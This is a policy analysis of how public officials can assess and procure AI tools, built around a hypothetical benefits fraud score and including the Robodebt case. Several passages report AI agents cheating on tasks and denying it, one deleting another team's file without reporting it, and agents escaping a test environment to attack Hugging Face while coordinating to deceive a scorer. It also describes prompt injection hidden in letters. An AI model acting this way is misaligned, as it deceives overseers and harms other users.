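Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that benefit claimants had reported each fortnight with their annual income from tax records divided by 26. It used no machine learning. A student might have earned A$13,000 from a job in the first half of the year and claimed benefit, with no earnings, in the second. The formula gave her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported none. Unless she could prove she had earned nothing in those fortnights, she received a demand for money she did not owe. The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

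Anyone could have checked that formula by hand, but spotting its fault took knowledge of benefits law and of how irregularly claimants work. Some officials had that knowledge. According to the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. From 2017 a tribunal member ruled against several of the debts, but the government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and the rulings were not published. In a log of overrides, a caseworker who refused to send these letters would have looked like someone resisting automation.

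### A refusal over the supplier's terms

Test results would not have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and in 2026 designated the company a supply-chain risk, arguing that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after supplying them was a danger. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court accepted the argument about influence and upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its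 Pentagon case*, 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). However accurate a tool is, it is reasonable for a buyer to worry that the supplier might change or withhold it in a crisis, and for the supplier to set limits on what it sells.

### Feedback, visibility and loss

In the other cases, there was a right answer that someone could have checked.

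| Case | When errors came to light | Who could see them | Who bore most of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flint | As soon as crews dug | The city and its contractor, then the courts and the public | Residents who waited longer with lead pipes |
| New York's lead-pipe records | Only if someone digs | Often nobody | Residents whose lead pipes the records miss |
| Flight 655 | After the missiles hit | Everyone | The people on the plane |
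| Hurricane forecasts | Within five days | Anyone | People in the storm's path |
| Dutch childcare benefits | After years | The families, whom officials and courts did not believe | The families |
| Robodebt | Early for some claimants, after years for the scheme | Claimants, a tribunal and government lawyers | Claimants |

Fast feedback helps only if the same decision is made repeatedly. The crew of the *Vincennes* learned of their mistake almost at once and could do nothing about it, whereas a hurricane forecaster makes another forecast six hours later. Feedback also has to matter to the decision-maker. Flint's officials had results as quick and clear as the hurricane center's, but the mayor got complaints about skipped streets and very few about wasted digs, and the delay harmed residents with lead pipes. The hurricane center publishes its own errors beside those of its models, so ignoring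 a good model damages its record.

In the Netherlands and Australia, the people these systems accused were the first to know the systems were wrong, but officials dismissed their objections as excuses from debtors. More training in AI would have done little to change that. It might have led a Dutch official to ask why the model used citizenship, but an Australian official would have needed to listen to the lawyers.

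## Testing and accreditation on behalf of officials

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center learn within days whether a model was right, and they know enough about storms to interpret the result. The head of the benefits office has neither advantage. She could still have good grounds for adopting a fraud score if she trusted the people who tested it, as she trusts the surveyor who inspected her building. But a test that satisfies a statistician may show her little about how well the score would work in her own office, so she needs more than one test and someone to explain the results.

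### From the supplier's report to the official's desk

A complete chain of assurance has five steps:

1. The developer documents the tool. One format is the model card, a standard record of a model's training data, intended use and possible limitations.
2. An independent tester tries the tool on data that the developer has not seen.
3. An accrediting body decides whether the tool meets minimum standards for a class of uses, such as ranking benefit claims for caseworkers to review.
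4. The office checks the tool on its own cases.
5. Someone summarises the findings in terms that the decision-maker can use.

The fraud score's supplier has taken only the first step, and its forty pages are no use to the person who has to decide.

Offices can share the cost of independent testing and accreditation. In the decision model, where 60 tools in 100 are reliable, a skilled check of one tool was worth 4.2 to the office that made it. If the check cost 20, no office would pay for it alone, but ten offices considering the same tool could split the cost, for a net gain of 2.2 each.

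The local check is harder to share. Suppose an accreditor is as accurate as the skilled assessor in the decision model, so it certifies 54 reliable scores and 4 unreliable ones out of every 100. That would be good enough for the official to adopt all 58, but the accreditor tested them on claims from the whole country. If a third of the 54 do badly in her district, perhaps because so many people there do seasonal work, only 36 of the 58 certified scores (62%) will work there. She needs 75%, so she should refuse them all. A local check as accurate as the accreditor's would pass about 32 of those 36 and 2 of the other 22. A score that passed both checks would have a 94% chance of working in her district.

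### Recommendations for British intelligence

In a tabletop exercise, Hughes and colleagues found senior British officials reluctant to act on a fictional classifier. Their six recommendations cover most of this chain and build on a system that intelligence analysts already had. The Butler Review of 2004 had found that several key judgements before the Iraq war did not properly reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them. In response, the government created a Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose standards include a fixed vocabulary for expressing likelihood.

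Hughes and colleagues want the same office to set standard wording for the uncertainty that AI adds. An analyst might start with a model's error rates at several thresholds and the origin of its training data. She would reduce these to two ratings, one for accuracy and one for past consistency, and combine them into a single rating of statistical confidence. That rating would help her choose the usual words for her report. The minister reading the report would need no new skill, and the analyst would still be responsible for judging the model properly.

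A single rating can hide useful differences. A fraud score that is excellent at detecting undeclared wages but poor at detecting undeclared partners might get the same middling rating as one that is mediocre at both. An official who saw only the rating would not know to trust the first score on wages.

Layered presentation, another of the recommendations, partly solves this. Everyone gets a conclusion that a non-specialist can read, and anyone who wants technical details can ask for them, for instance in an annex. But Hughes and colleagues warn that describing a tool in detail may lead decision-makers to give it too much weight and disregard other sources. They think analysts need not label every use of AI, and they ask for guidance on when a report should mention it.

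Hughes and colleagues also recommend reviewing what training analysts need and giving decision-makers basic briefings on AI and how experts test it. When a high-stakes decision depends on AI, they recommend short, optional expert briefings immediately before the meeting. One participant in the exercise felt unable to make a policy decision "without prior expert discussion and assurance".

Access to experts may not be enough. The UK's Covid-19 Inquiry heard that Boris Johnson, as prime minister, struggled with key terms, statistics and charts even though a committee of scientists advised him. If briefings are optional, the officials who most overestimate their understanding may skip them.

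The last recommendation is accreditation at two levels. A central programme would check that each AI system met minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and came with a record of its biases and what its developers had done about them. Each intelligence body would then decide whether an accredited system suited a particular problem, and the programme would accredit the body's process for making that decision. This division makes sense because a model may suit only one narrow purpose and have no track record that anyone else could use.

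Governments have issued some broader guidance since 2024. According to the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, the UK government's AI Playbook of February 2025 gives public bodies ten principles, one of which is to "have the right assurance in place". The principle does not define the right assurance, which an accreditation programme would have to do. A US policy of April 2025 requires federal agencies to follow minimum risk-management practices for high-impact AI, but Brookings found that agencies' inventories often lacked the information needed to check whether they were following them.

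### Who tests AI for governments in late 2026

The US government's main centre for testing advanced AI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that the centre developed with Scale AI. The answers to the questions could serve good or bad ends. Scale ran about 30 leading models on the test. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as one that might be dangerous. The government chose chemistry because it is important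 for national security, so the results will not help anyone choose software for a benefits office. Max Fenkell, who heads Scale's policy work, says the company could easily build similar tests in any field the government cares about.

The centre's present condition makes that less likely. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, so officials who cannot see its findings cannot rely on them. Two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could tone down findings to suit the industry, while others hope that closer ties will bring the centre more money. The White House also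 has a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but is not releasing it publicly, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

NIST also launched a separate programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. It will grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It starts with quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). Public safety is the closest of these to ordinary government work.

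The UK's AI Security Institute has studied the behaviour of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks, often by operating other software. It tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). An office considering letting an agent update claimants' records should therefore check the records themselves, because the agent's own account of its work is poor evidence.

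The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other US agencies, comes closest to testing AI tools on behalf of the head of the benefits office. It runs USAi, an AI platform for federal agencies. *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reports that the platform became a paid service in September 2026. The GSA now aims to handle acquisition and testing for the agencies that pay, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026). Shared testing saves agencies from repeating the same work, but a fee may deter small agencies that have the least expertise of their own.

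Officials may also meet FedRAMP authorisation, a different kind of approval that covers the security of cloud services US agencies use. In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for government work through a version of ChatGPT that already had this authorisation. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, notes that one of the advanced models had helped carry out an autonomous digital attack weeks before. FedRAMP authorisation does not establish how well a model does a caseworker's job or how it behaves as an agent. New models can also be added to an approved product, so an office's software may change without any change to its authorisation.

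| Body or scheme | What it examines | What a caseworker's employer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | National security risks, such as help with dangerous chemistry | Very little about casework, and recent safety reports are not public |
| NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | Performance in quantum science, genomics and public safety | How to test a model on data it has not seen |
| UK AI Security Institute | Risky behaviour, such as cheating on cybersecurity tasks | How closely to supervise an agent |
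| GSA's USAi | AI services for federal agencies | Which general tools a central buyer has tested |
| FedRAMP | Security of cloud services | Whether a service meets federal security requirements |

None of the tests described here covers the fraud score, a specialised tool that scores one country's benefit claims.

### How often AI agents cheat

Private testers publish some of what these public bodies do not. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring or by reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another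 team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. These are eight of the results:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
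| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

An official who picked one of these eight at random could expect it to cheat in about 20% of runs, 25 times as often as the best one. If the same rates held in her office, the best agent would cheat on 8 of every 1,000 tasks and the worst on 628. Officials therefore benefit greatly from being able to tell such systems apart. So do careful developers, who would otherwise be selling in a market for lemons, where buyers won't pay more for quality they can't detect.

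A familiar brand is a poor substitute for a test because models from the same company can differ widely. Google's models appear near both ends of the full range of results, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for Opus 5. A certificate should therefore name the exact version tested.

Small differences in the ranking mean less. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to Astra's or close to Neon's. The ranking also depends on which hazard is tested. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. For instance, a claimant could add invisible text to a letter to instruct the agent to approve the claim. An office whose agent reads letters from the public might care more about prompt injection than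 about cheating.

Another test, the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found much smaller differences between models. It gave 13 models from four developers tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found cheating rates from 0% to 13.9%. The two tests covered different models, so their figures do not contradict each other. But cheating rates also depend on the tasks, and neither test used benefit claims.

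Who pays the tester also matters. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside testers that the companies choose. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund testers. Gray Swan's tracker, which appeared two months later, is a partial exception because the company pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. However, Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

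A supplier that picks its own tester has a reason to pick a lenient one. In the decision model, if a tester passes 90% of good tools, the official should act on its certificate only if it passes fewer than 45% of bad ones. Above that level, she should refuse even certified tools, and honest suppliers gain nothing from passing.

### Why a good score may not carry over to real work

A model can do well on a test because its training data included the questions. Fenkell told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the test itself and their scores stop reflecting wider ability. Scale and Gray Swan therefore keep their questions private. This keeps the tests useful for longer, but outsiders cannot check whether the questions are good, so officials have to trust the testers even more.

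Agents can also get high scores without doing the task. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses past cases to identify eight recurring flaws in agent benchmarks that make this possible. It reports that leading models exploit such flaws spontaneously, even when they have not overfitted to the test. NIST advises evaluators to think about loopholes as models become better at solving problems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

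Flawed tests can make simpler tools look too accurate as well, without any cheating. Suppose the supplier's test data for the fraud score include a field that investigators fill in only after they have found fraud. The score could use that field to identify almost every false claim in the test, but the field would be empty for new claims. Someone who knows how the office keeps its records might spot this problem more easily than an expert in machine learning.

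Newer models also detect tests more often, and a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use. If so, Gray Swan's rates are too low for the models that detect tests best. Trying a tool on an office's everyday claims should give it fewer clues that it is being tested.

Even an accurate test result goes out of date. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning models got worse over time in 91% of cases, as new data diverged from their training data. A change in benefit rules could suddenly make the fraud score less accurate. An accreditor should give each certificate an expiry date and require a new test after any major change to the tool or the rules.

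The OECD quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that governments need to evaluate AI tools in context and against existing methods. General benchmarks seldom do either. A fraud score that catches 60% of false claims is worse than the existing method if caseworkers already catch 70%, and an office can find out its caseworkers' rate only from its own records.

### What people do with a certificate

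Testing helps only if officials respond to the results. The accuracy ratings in Erlei and colleagues' market experiment worked like an imperfect certificate because some bad systems also had high ratings. When six of the ten systems were bad, a system chosen at random was right 45% of the time and a highly rated one was right 65% of the time. People working alone were assumed to be right 55% of the time. Participants who saw the ratings should therefore have delegated every decision to a highly rated system, and those who did not see them should have delegated none.

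The ratings helped people choose a better system but did not make them more willing to delegate. Similarly, a certificate may help an office choose a better supplier without persuading a reluctant official to adopt any tool.

The West Point cadets responded to the mere claim of extensive testing, while most of the Dutch civil servants overrode a score despite its stated accuracy. Neither experiment shows how officials respond to a certificate from an accreditor they know and trust.

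Critics of accreditation worry that officials will stop questioning a tool once it is approved. A caseworker might follow a certified score against the evidence in a file, and her manager might stop looking at error rates because someone else already has. Accreditors can also test the wrong thing. One that checked only whether Australia's Robodebt software did its arithmetic correctly would have approved it.

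But accreditation is meant to replace some of an official's own scrutiny, and repeating the accreditor's work badly can do harm. Suppose that the 58 certified scores, 54 of them good, work as well in the official's office as they did in the accreditor's tests. Adopting them all gains 4.2 per tool considered. If she also requires each one to pass her own weak check, which rejects 40% of good tools and 60% of bad ones, the gain falls to about 2.8, because the check keeps out two or three bad scores but also more than twenty good ones. With these numbers, a second check is worth making only if it rejects bad tools at least 4.5 times as often as good ones.

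An official with little technical skill is unlikely to meet that standard by rereading the supplier's error tables. She is more likely to meet it by asking questions the accreditor did not, such as whether the score flags seasonal workers with legitimate earnings, or whether the law allows her office to stop a payment because of the score.

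## Skills, procurement and local trials inside an agency

Caseworkers and lawyers can ask useful questions about a fraud score without knowing what an area under the curve is, so the head of the benefits office can share the job of assessing it with them. But they can only help if the contract lets them test the score and the office tries it on its own claims.

### Who has to judge what

| Role | What this person has to judge | A question about the fraud score | What this person can leave to others |
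|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Whether the government should use such a tool at all | What happens to an honest family that it flags? | Accuracy figures |
| Head of the office | Whether the evidence fits her claims, and what each kind of mistake costs | Does it do better than my caseworkers do now? | The design of the test |
| Buyer | Whether the contract lets the office test the tool and stop using it | Can we run it on our own claims before we pay? | The choice of statistical test |
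| Caseworker | Whether the score has missed something in one claim | Does it take into account that this employer went bankrupt? | Average accuracy |
| Technical evaluator | Whether the test results support the supplier's claims | Did the test data include anything that investigators added later? | The harm done by stopping an honest claim |

In the decision model, the evaluator determines how well the office's check separates reliable tools from unreliable ones. The head of the office supplies the benefit and loss that set the threshold for adoption. The two have to talk, because an evaluator who doesn't know how much harm a stopped payment does may recommend a tool that the office should refuse.

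US federal rules divide the work in a similar way. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set them out in two memoranda in April 2025, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. The first, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, requires each agency to appoint a chief AI officer with "significant expertise in AI". Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Someone in the agency who did not help develop such a tool must review the assessment of its likely effects, and a named official then signs to accept the risk.

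OMB wants the official who signs off on a tool to be at the lowest appropriate level, which puts the decision close to the people who know the work. But an official who signs alone may bear more of the blame if the tool fails, and so have a reason to refuse even good tools.

A general AI course would teach all five people much the same things, such as how a model learns from data and why it may fail on unfamiliar cases. The minister might ask better questions afterwards, but the buyer still would not know which contract terms to demand, and the caseworker would not know what this particular score leaves out. Pakistani judges who took a course on their own AI assistant used it four times as much as those who took a general one. M-25-21 also requires people who operate high-impact AI to get training specific to the system and how they use it. An evaluator's skills take much longer to learn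 than a short course, so small offices will probably have to hire or share an evaluator.

### Training rules that start after adoption

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025 to organisations that supply or use AI, including public bodies. The European Commission's *AI talent skills and literacy* describes the original rule, which required these organisations to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who deal with AI systems. The EU weakened the rule in 2026. National market surveillance authorities enforce it.

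The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that duty in July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. According to the preamble, a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. An office could probably comply by running a general course, even if its head still could not understand the supplier's report.

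A stricter duty will apply from December 2027. Public bodies that use AI to decide who is eligible for benefits will have to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Omnibus postponed this duty from August 2026.

The UK government's AI Playbook says that public bodies should have the skills they need to use AI and should involve their commercial staff from the start. The guidance does not say how a department could show that its staff are skilled enough.

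Most of these duties begin once an organisation uses AI, so an office that refuses every fraud score because nobody there can read a test report has no operators to train. Training rules may therefore reduce careless use but do little about refusals caused by a lack of skill. M-25-21 goes slightly further by requiring large agencies' AI strategies to include a plan for AI literacy among non-specialist staff involved with AI.

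### Compliance and the shortage of experts

US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply OMB's minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. The practices include testing before deployment, training, monitoring and a way for people to appeal. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and checked their published inventories.

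| Agency | What FedScoop found that month |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on every required practice for 90 high-impact uses, and withdrew or retired four others |
| NASA | Said that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use and gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact, and had not met every requirement for another |
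| Energy | Reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services | Had not posted updated inventories |

An inventory shows that an agency says it tested a tool, but not whether the test was any good. It is also hard to tell from outside whether a reclassification corrects an earlier mistake or is a way to avoid the work.

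M-25-21 presumes that AI used to screen job applicants is high-impact if it is a principal basis for a decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). That may be right if staff read the applications themselves. The benefits office could make the same argument about its fraud score, because caseworkers make the final decision. But if they stop nearly every claim it flags without opening the file, the score is the basis for the decision, even if the office's procedures leave it to caseworkers. The office can find out whether this happens only by studying what its caseworkers do.

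The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases in detail for its report *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Officials at all five agencies it interviewed said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists. Staff buying a system to help assess veterans' benefit claims struggled to set criteria for choosing a supplier because they lacked technical expertise. Buyers in that position may choose on price or presentation because they have no better way to compare bids.

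GAO's evidence comes from interviews and contracts, so it does not show how many experts agencies have hired or lost. M-25-21 strongly encourages agencies to recruit and keep technical staff. A month before OMB issued it, however, the General Services Administration (GSA) closed 18F, an in-house team that helped other agencies buy and build software. Agencies without their own evaluators can no longer call on that team.

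### Buying as a way of assessing

A buyer can partly make up for an office's lack of skill by requiring the supplier to provide evidence that the office can use. The second memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), shows what to ask for. It applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid or renew from 30 September 2025, but not to national security systems.

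Before awarding a contract, agencies must test the tools suppliers offer "to the greatest extent practicable". (GAO's summary of the rules describes this testing only as encouraged.) Contracts must also let agencies keep testing tools in use. Agencies must run independent tests on data they choose themselves. The data should resemble the cases the tool will handle, and the supplier should not have access to it. The supplier must allow enough access and time for the tests, and may not stop an agency from sharing the results internally.

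Other contract terms make it easier for an agency to leave a supplier. They cover the agency's rights to its data and to any models made for it, the transfer of knowledge to a new supplier, and clear pricing. OMB also suggests deciding in advance what would make the agency stop using the tool. An easy exit, like a supplier's guarantee, means that an official needs less confidence in a tool before adopting it.

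An office can test a tool without seeing its code. M-25-21 suggests submitting cases and looking at the output, or sending the supplier test data and getting results back. The second method conflicts with M-25-22's advice to keep test data from the supplier. The office can avoid this conflict by sending old claims without their outcomes. The supplier returns a score for each claim, and the office's evaluator compares the scores with what investigators found. The supplier then cannot tune the scores to the answers or leave out the claims it got wrong.

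A small office may have too little bargaining power to get any of this. Companies were reluctant to answer when San José, California, asked about privacy and their use of data, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. City staff found that other public bodies had the same problem, and about 50 of them met in November 2023 to form what became the GovAI Coalition. By March 2024 it had more than 150 members, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), in a publication co-written by a city employee. That month the coalition published standard contract clauses and an "AI FactSheet", on which bidders describe what a system can do, how it works and what harm it might cause.

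If four suppliers fill in the same FactSheet and one leaves out its error rates, even a buyer with no training in statistics will notice, which helps with the lemons problem. But suppliers write the answers themselves, and the form does not verify them. The FactSheet is therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for replacing tests.

Members also need to share what happened after they bought a tool. Nikiforova and colleagues describe how public bodies that are unsure what to do copy what they see as best practice elsewhere. If ten offices buy a fraud score because an eleventh did, their purchases are no further evidence that it works.

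### Where US buyers lacked the right to test

GAO found several purchases in which the contract left officials unable to check what they were getting. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help draft local plans for reducing disaster damage. FEMA used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. This limited the terms it could add, so it could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award. The tool was no longer in use by February 2026.

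Maven picks out possible targets in aerial and satellite images. The Defense Department bought early versions without clear requirements in order to get them quickly, and officials then found that they could not hold suppliers to account. Later contracts included performance measures, and officials used small contracts with several suppliers to test their products before buying on a larger scale.

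Suppliers sometimes add AI that an agency did not request. The GSA, for example, bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the supplier added a chatbot. In such cases, the agency has no requirements to test the tool against.

Veterans Affairs leaders told GAO that a standard contract can take two years to award. If the supplier replaces its model in that time, the agency may have tested a product it will never receive, so it needs to test the current version before signing.

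GAO studied contracts dated from September 2018 to February 2025, before M-25-22. They show why buyers need such terms, but not whether the new rules secure them.

### A shadow trial of the fraud score

The head of the benefits office now has a contract that allows testing. She can run a shadow trial, in which the tool scores claims alongside her caseworkers' own assessments without affecting any decisions. Under M-25-21, an agency assessing a high-impact tool must make a similar comparison, setting out the tool's expected benefits against existing ways of working.

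Suppose caseworkers judge whether each of 1,000 doubtful claims is honest or false, without seeing a tool's score. The tool sorts the same claims, and investigators later establish which were false.

| | Staff right | Staff wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool right** | 780 | 100 | 880 |
| **Tool wrong** | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| **Total** | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The tool was right in 60 more cases than the staff. To see whether that could be luck, the evaluator can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the 140 cases in which one was right and the other wrong. If the two were equally accurate, each should win about 70 of these. The test compares the gap between their wins with the number of disagreements:

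(100 − 40)² / (100 + 40) = 3,600 / 140 = 25.7

Results above 3.84 are usually considered unlikely to be luck. If the tool and the staff were equally accurate, a result of 25.7 or more would occur in about four of every ten million trials. The 95% confidence interval for the tool's lead is about 3.7 to 8.3 percentage points.

To find out whether the tool or the caseworker is more accurate, investigators need to check only the 140 claims on which the two disagree, because the other claims do not affect the difference in accuracy. At £200 a check, that costs £28,000, compared with £200,000 for all 1,000 claims. The investigators should not know which answer came from the tool. To estimate the tool's overall accuracy, they would also have to check a random sample of the claims on which it agreed with the caseworker.

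Suppose the office had run a pilot with only 50 claims and seen the same pattern. The tool would have been right in 44 and the staff in 41, with seven disagreements, of which the tool was right in five and the staff in two. With so few disagreements, the evaluator can calculate the probability directly, as for seven tosses of a fair coin. The chance of five or more heads is 29/128, and doubling it to allow for an equally uneven result in the staff's favour gives a p-value of about 0.45. A split of six to one would still give 0.125, and only seven to none would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

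The pilot is weak evidence that the tool is better than the staff, though a reluctant official might read it as showing that the tool is no better. Its result is about 1.9 times as likely if the tool wins five in seven disagreements on average as it is if the tool and the staff are equally accurate. In the decision model, an official who thought that 60% of tools were reliable needed a result at least twice as likely with a reliable tool as with an unreliable one. If "unreliable" means no better than her staff, the pilot falls just short of that threshold and the full trial easily exceeds it. An office that runs only tiny pilots could therefore repeatedly reject good tools for lack of evidence.

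If the tool is as good as the full trial suggests, about 300 claims would give the office an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. OMB exempts pilots from its minimum practices for high-impact AI if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer approves them. A shadow trial can cover many claims and still have only small effects, because nobody gains or loses a benefit from it.

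### Costs, groups and updates

A tool that makes fewer mistakes can still do more harm. Suppose that in all 100 disagreements where the tool was right, staff would have paid a false claim, and in the 40 where it was wrong, it flagged an honest one. If stopping an honest claim does three times as much harm as paying a false one, letting the tool decide would add 120 units of harm and prevent only 100. Following the tool on its own is worthwhile only if stopping an honest claim does less than 2.5 times as much harm as paying a false one. The head of the office or the minister has to choose that ratio, not the evaluator.

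The office might still use the score to prompt a second look. In this example, it flagged 140 claims that staff would have paid, and 100 of them were false. A second look would find those 100, and no honest family would lose money because of the score alone.

The evaluator should also compare results for different groups of claimants. Suppose that 28 of the 140 disagreements concern seasonal workers, and the tool wins only 8 of them. Among everyone else, it wins 92 to 20. The overall result would hide the staff's better performance with seasonal workers. The p-value for that group is about 0.04, which is only moderate evidence. If the evaluator compared ten groups in which the tool and the staff were equally good, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one result below 0.05. She should therefore choose the groups before the trial and retest any worrying result on new claims. Meanwhile,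 the office could leave seasonal workers' claims to its caseworkers.

When the supplier releases a new version of the tool, the office can run both versions on the same claims and use McNemar's test again, this time on the cases where they disagree. OMB encourages agencies to require suppliers to meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or to restore the old one if the new one falls short. It also suggests requiring notice of new AI features. The staff who run USAi, GSA's AI platform, told GAO that they test leading models repeatedly, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

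The office should keep adding recent claims to this test and retire those that the supplier has seen many times, even without their outcomes.

A shadow trial compares the tool with the staff, so it doesn't show how well staff will decide when they use the tool. If the tool does well in the trial, the office could give its score to randomly chosen teams first and compare their decisions with those of the other teams.

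### Logging overrides and returning outcomes

Once caseworkers use the score, the office should log each claim's score, the version of the tool, the caseworker's decision, her reason if she departed from the score, and later the outcome. In a sample of claims, caseworkers should also record a decision before they see the score, because otherwise nobody can tell whether they relied on the score.

Suppose that caseworkers override the score 300 times and investigators check every case. Each caseworker has given one of two reasons.

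| Reason for the override | Number | Caseworker right | Score right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I know something the score doesn't take into account" | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| "The score looks wrong" | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| Total | 300 | 140 | 160 |

A manager who saw only the totals might ban overrides, which would raise the number of right decisions from 140 to 160. Allowing overrides only when the caseworker knows a fact that the score leaves out, and following the score in the other 200 cases, would raise it to 220. But if the office accepts only one reason, caseworkers will soon learn to give it. The office should therefore require them to name the missing fact, so that a colleague can check it.

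Logging overrides can also change how often they happen. If a caseworker has to fill in a form to override the score but not to follow it, she has a reason to follow it when she is tired. The office could reduce this effect by also asking for a reason in a random sample of the cases where she agreed with the score.

The caseworkers then need to see the outcomes. A monthly summary could show each team which of its overrides were right and where the team and the score each made mistakes. Hurricane forecasters learn within days whether they were right, whereas a fraud investigation may take months. The office must also investigate a random sample of claims that nobody flagged, because otherwise it learns the outcomes only of claims that were flagged (the selective labels problem).

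M-25-21 requires agencies to monitor high-impact tools and, where appropriate, let the people who use them give feedback. It does not mention logs of overrides. A caseworker can also give feedback on a tool's scores for years without learning how often she was right.

### Which practices researchers have tested

| Practice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Training staff to use one tool | A randomised trial with Pakistani judges increased use, but did not test whether they could choose between tools |
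| Teaching officials to judge evidence | A randomised trial in Pakistan changed which evidence officials acted on, but did not involve AI |
| Testing on the agency's own data before buying | A US rule, supported by GAO's accounts of purchases that went badly without testing, but not by a comparison of outcomes |
| Supplier fact sheets | A recommendation, which relies on suppliers' own answers |
| Shadow trials | The statistics are well established, but experiments suggest that seeing a tool's mistakes can put people off it |
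| Logging overrides with reasons | A recommendation. Researchers have used records of overrides to find poor decisions, which does not show that logging reasons prevents them |
| Returning outcomes to staff | Hurricane forecasters get quick feedback and use AI well, but 30 rounds of feedback barely corrected people's beliefs in the market experiment |

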